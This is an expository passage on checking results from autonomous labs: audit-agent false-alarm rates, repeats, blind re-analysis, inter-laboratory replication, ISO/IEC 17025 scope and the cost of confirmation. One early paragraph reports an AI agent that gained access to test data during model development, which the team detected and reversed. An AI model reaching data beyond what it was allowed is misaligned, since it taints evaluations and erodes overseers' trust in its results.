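The value of an audit agent's warning depends on how common errors are. Suppose that the agent finds 96.5% of wrong claims and also flags 3.5% of correct ones. If half of the claims are wrong, as they might be in a test, 96.5% of its warnings are right. In a careful laboratory where only 2% of the claims are wrong, the share is

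0.02 × 0.965 / (0.02 × 0.965 + 0.98 × 0.035) = 36%

Most warnings would then be false alarms. The agent would still save time, because a person could check about 5% of the claims and find nearly all the wrong ones.

The audit agents also found an error that nobody had planted. An agent had gained access to the test data during model development. The team identified the round in which this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access and repeated the affected work.

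### What carries over to physical laboratories

A physical laboratory can use the same methods for everything that happens in software. An audit agent could have found that "88%" was the average of three batches out of five. It could also compare the written protocol with the commands the robot received, as Shen and colleagues compared reports with code.

Methods for reproducing computational results don't fully extend to physical samples. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun a repository, but they can't obtain a powder that way. Restoring a checkpoint has no exact equivalent either, because a laboratory can't recover a sample it has dissolved. It can, however, keep part of every important sample, sealed and labelled, together with some of the starting powders. If oxide X turns out to contain an impurity, the retained powder may show whether the impurity was there from the beginning.

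Physical records also need more context than computational ones. Suppose each diffraction scan takes ten minutes and the instrument's clock is ten minutes slow. Software that matches scans to vials by time will assign every scan to the previous vial, and all the files will look complete. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, commands, measurements and device responses share a timeline and link explicitly to the events that caused them. The design also flags missing or outdated readings, so the software can't silently treat an old temperature as a new one. Zhang and colleagues have built only an initial version of the control software and have yet to validate the design systematically on hardware.

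### Four ways to confirm a claim

Confirmation requires new evidence, or at least a new look at the old evidence by someone with no stake in the answer.

A repeat in the same laboratory can reveal an accident in one run, but not an error that all the runs share, such as a thermometer that reads 20 °C high. The repeat is more informative if a different person does it with a new batch of powders and a different furnace.

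*Blind re-analysis* tests the interpretation. A colleague removes the labels from the raw files, mixes them with files from samples known not to contain X, and gives them all to an analyst who doesn't know the target or the software's conclusion. The extra files show how often the analyst finds X where there is none. Suppose the analyst finds X in nine of the ten claimed samples. That is good evidence if the analyst finds X in none of ten samples without it, but weak evidence if the analyst finds it in six of them. The manual re-analysis of A-Lab's patterns wasn't blind, since the same team checked its own claims.

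A check by another method, such as measuring composition after diffraction, should use the same powder. A new batch might differ, so if the results disagreed, nobody would know whether the method or the batch was the cause.

*Another laboratory* brings different instruments, chemicals and people. It can receive the powder, the recipe or both. Measuring the original powder tests whether it is X, while following the recipe tests whether other people can make X. They may fail even if the first powder was exactly what the paper claimed. The second laboratory should work from the written recipe alone, because outside advice can supply a step that the paper left out. If both laboratories use the same phase library, someone should also analyse the data with a different one.

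A few laboratories can be worth more than many repeats. Suppose that results vary by 2 percentage points between repeats in one laboratory, and by 4 points between laboratories because of differences in thermometers, powders and habits. With *L* laboratories and *n* repeats in each, the standard error of the average is

√(4²/*L* + 2²/(*L* × *n*))

| Design | Experiments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
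| One laboratory, 5 repeats | 5 | 4.1 |
| One laboratory, 100 repeats | 100 | 4.0 |
| Five laboratories, one experiment each | 5 | 2.0 |

An autonomous laboratory can easily run the second design, but the 95 extra experiments barely improve the estimate. A standard error calculated from the laboratory's own repeats would be only 0.2, because those repeats contain no information about differences between laboratories.

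Clinical testing or other researchers' papers provided outside evidence for AutoDNA's KRAS reading, six of Adam's conclusions and some of A-Lab's targets. No second laboratory followed the autonomous system's recipe in any of these cases, so they don't test whether the recipe is reproducible.

### What ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation covers

ISO/IEC 17025:2017 is the current international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assess laboratories against it and publish the scope of each accreditation (the tests or calibrations it covers).

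The standard addresses many of the weaknesses in the oxide X example. It requires a laboratory to use competent staff and suitable equipment, and to trace its calibrations to recognised references. The laboratory must also validate its methods where necessary, evaluate measurement uncertainty, keep technical records, and control its data and software. It must monitor the validity of its results, including by comparison with other laboratories where possible and appropriate. A common form of comparison is proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends similar samples to many laboratories and compares their answers.

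Accreditation covers the laboratory's competence in the listed work. It doesn't certify every conclusion people draw from the results. Suppose an accredited laboratory measures the metals in the powder that is supposed to be X. Its report can support a claim about how much of each metal was in the sample it received, within a stated uncertainty. It doesn't establish that the sample represents the rest of the batch, that the atoms have the predicted arrangement, that the recipe works elsewhere or that X is new. The accreditation applies to the measurement only if its scope includes that test.

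A closed loop is hard to fit into an accreditation scope because its procedure may change in every run. Its balance, thermometers and diffractometer are easier to cover because they do the same job each time. An autonomous laboratory could therefore leave its search unaccredited and send the final samples to an accredited laboratory for the most important measurements.

A certified result for oxide X might then read: "A second laboratory followed the published recipe four times. In three attempts, X made up 70% to 85% of the crystalline material, and the measured composition agreed with X within the stated uncertainty. The laboratory did not examine whether X is new." A chemist could rely on this result, although it is less impressive than the original sentence about 88% purity.

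### When confirmation is worth its cost

Confirmation can cost more than the original experiment, so a laboratory has to choose which claims deserve it. In an invented example, 20% of a laboratory's claims are wrong. Each check removes some of the wrong claims that are left, and for simplicity none of them rejects a correct claim:

| Check, in order | Cost | Wrong claims left | Loss avoided if an error costs $5,000 | Loss avoided if an error costs $500,000 |
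|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat in the same laboratory | $200 | 15% | $250 | $25,000 |
| Blind re-analysis | $500 | 10.5% | $225 | $22,500 |
| Another method | $1,500 | 4.2% | $315 | $31,500 |
| Another laboratory | $10,000 | 1.3% | $147 | $14,700 |

If an error costs $5,000, perhaps in a few wasted experiments, only the repeat is worth its price. If a company is about to spend $500,000 on a factory trial of X, all four checks are worth their price. The last check costs $10,000 and saves $14,700. A company that can get the same repeat for $5,000 should clearly do so, but one that has to pay $20,000 might prefer a small trial.

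The laboratory that would pay to confirm a result often doesn't bear the loss if the result is wrong. It may save $10,000 by skipping the outside repeat while ten other groups each waste $5,000 on a recipe that doesn't work. Funders and journals can correct for this by paying for outside repeats of the claims that others are most likely to build on. For other claims, the laboratory can state which checks it has done and keep some of the powder, so that the first group with a serious use for X can have it tested.
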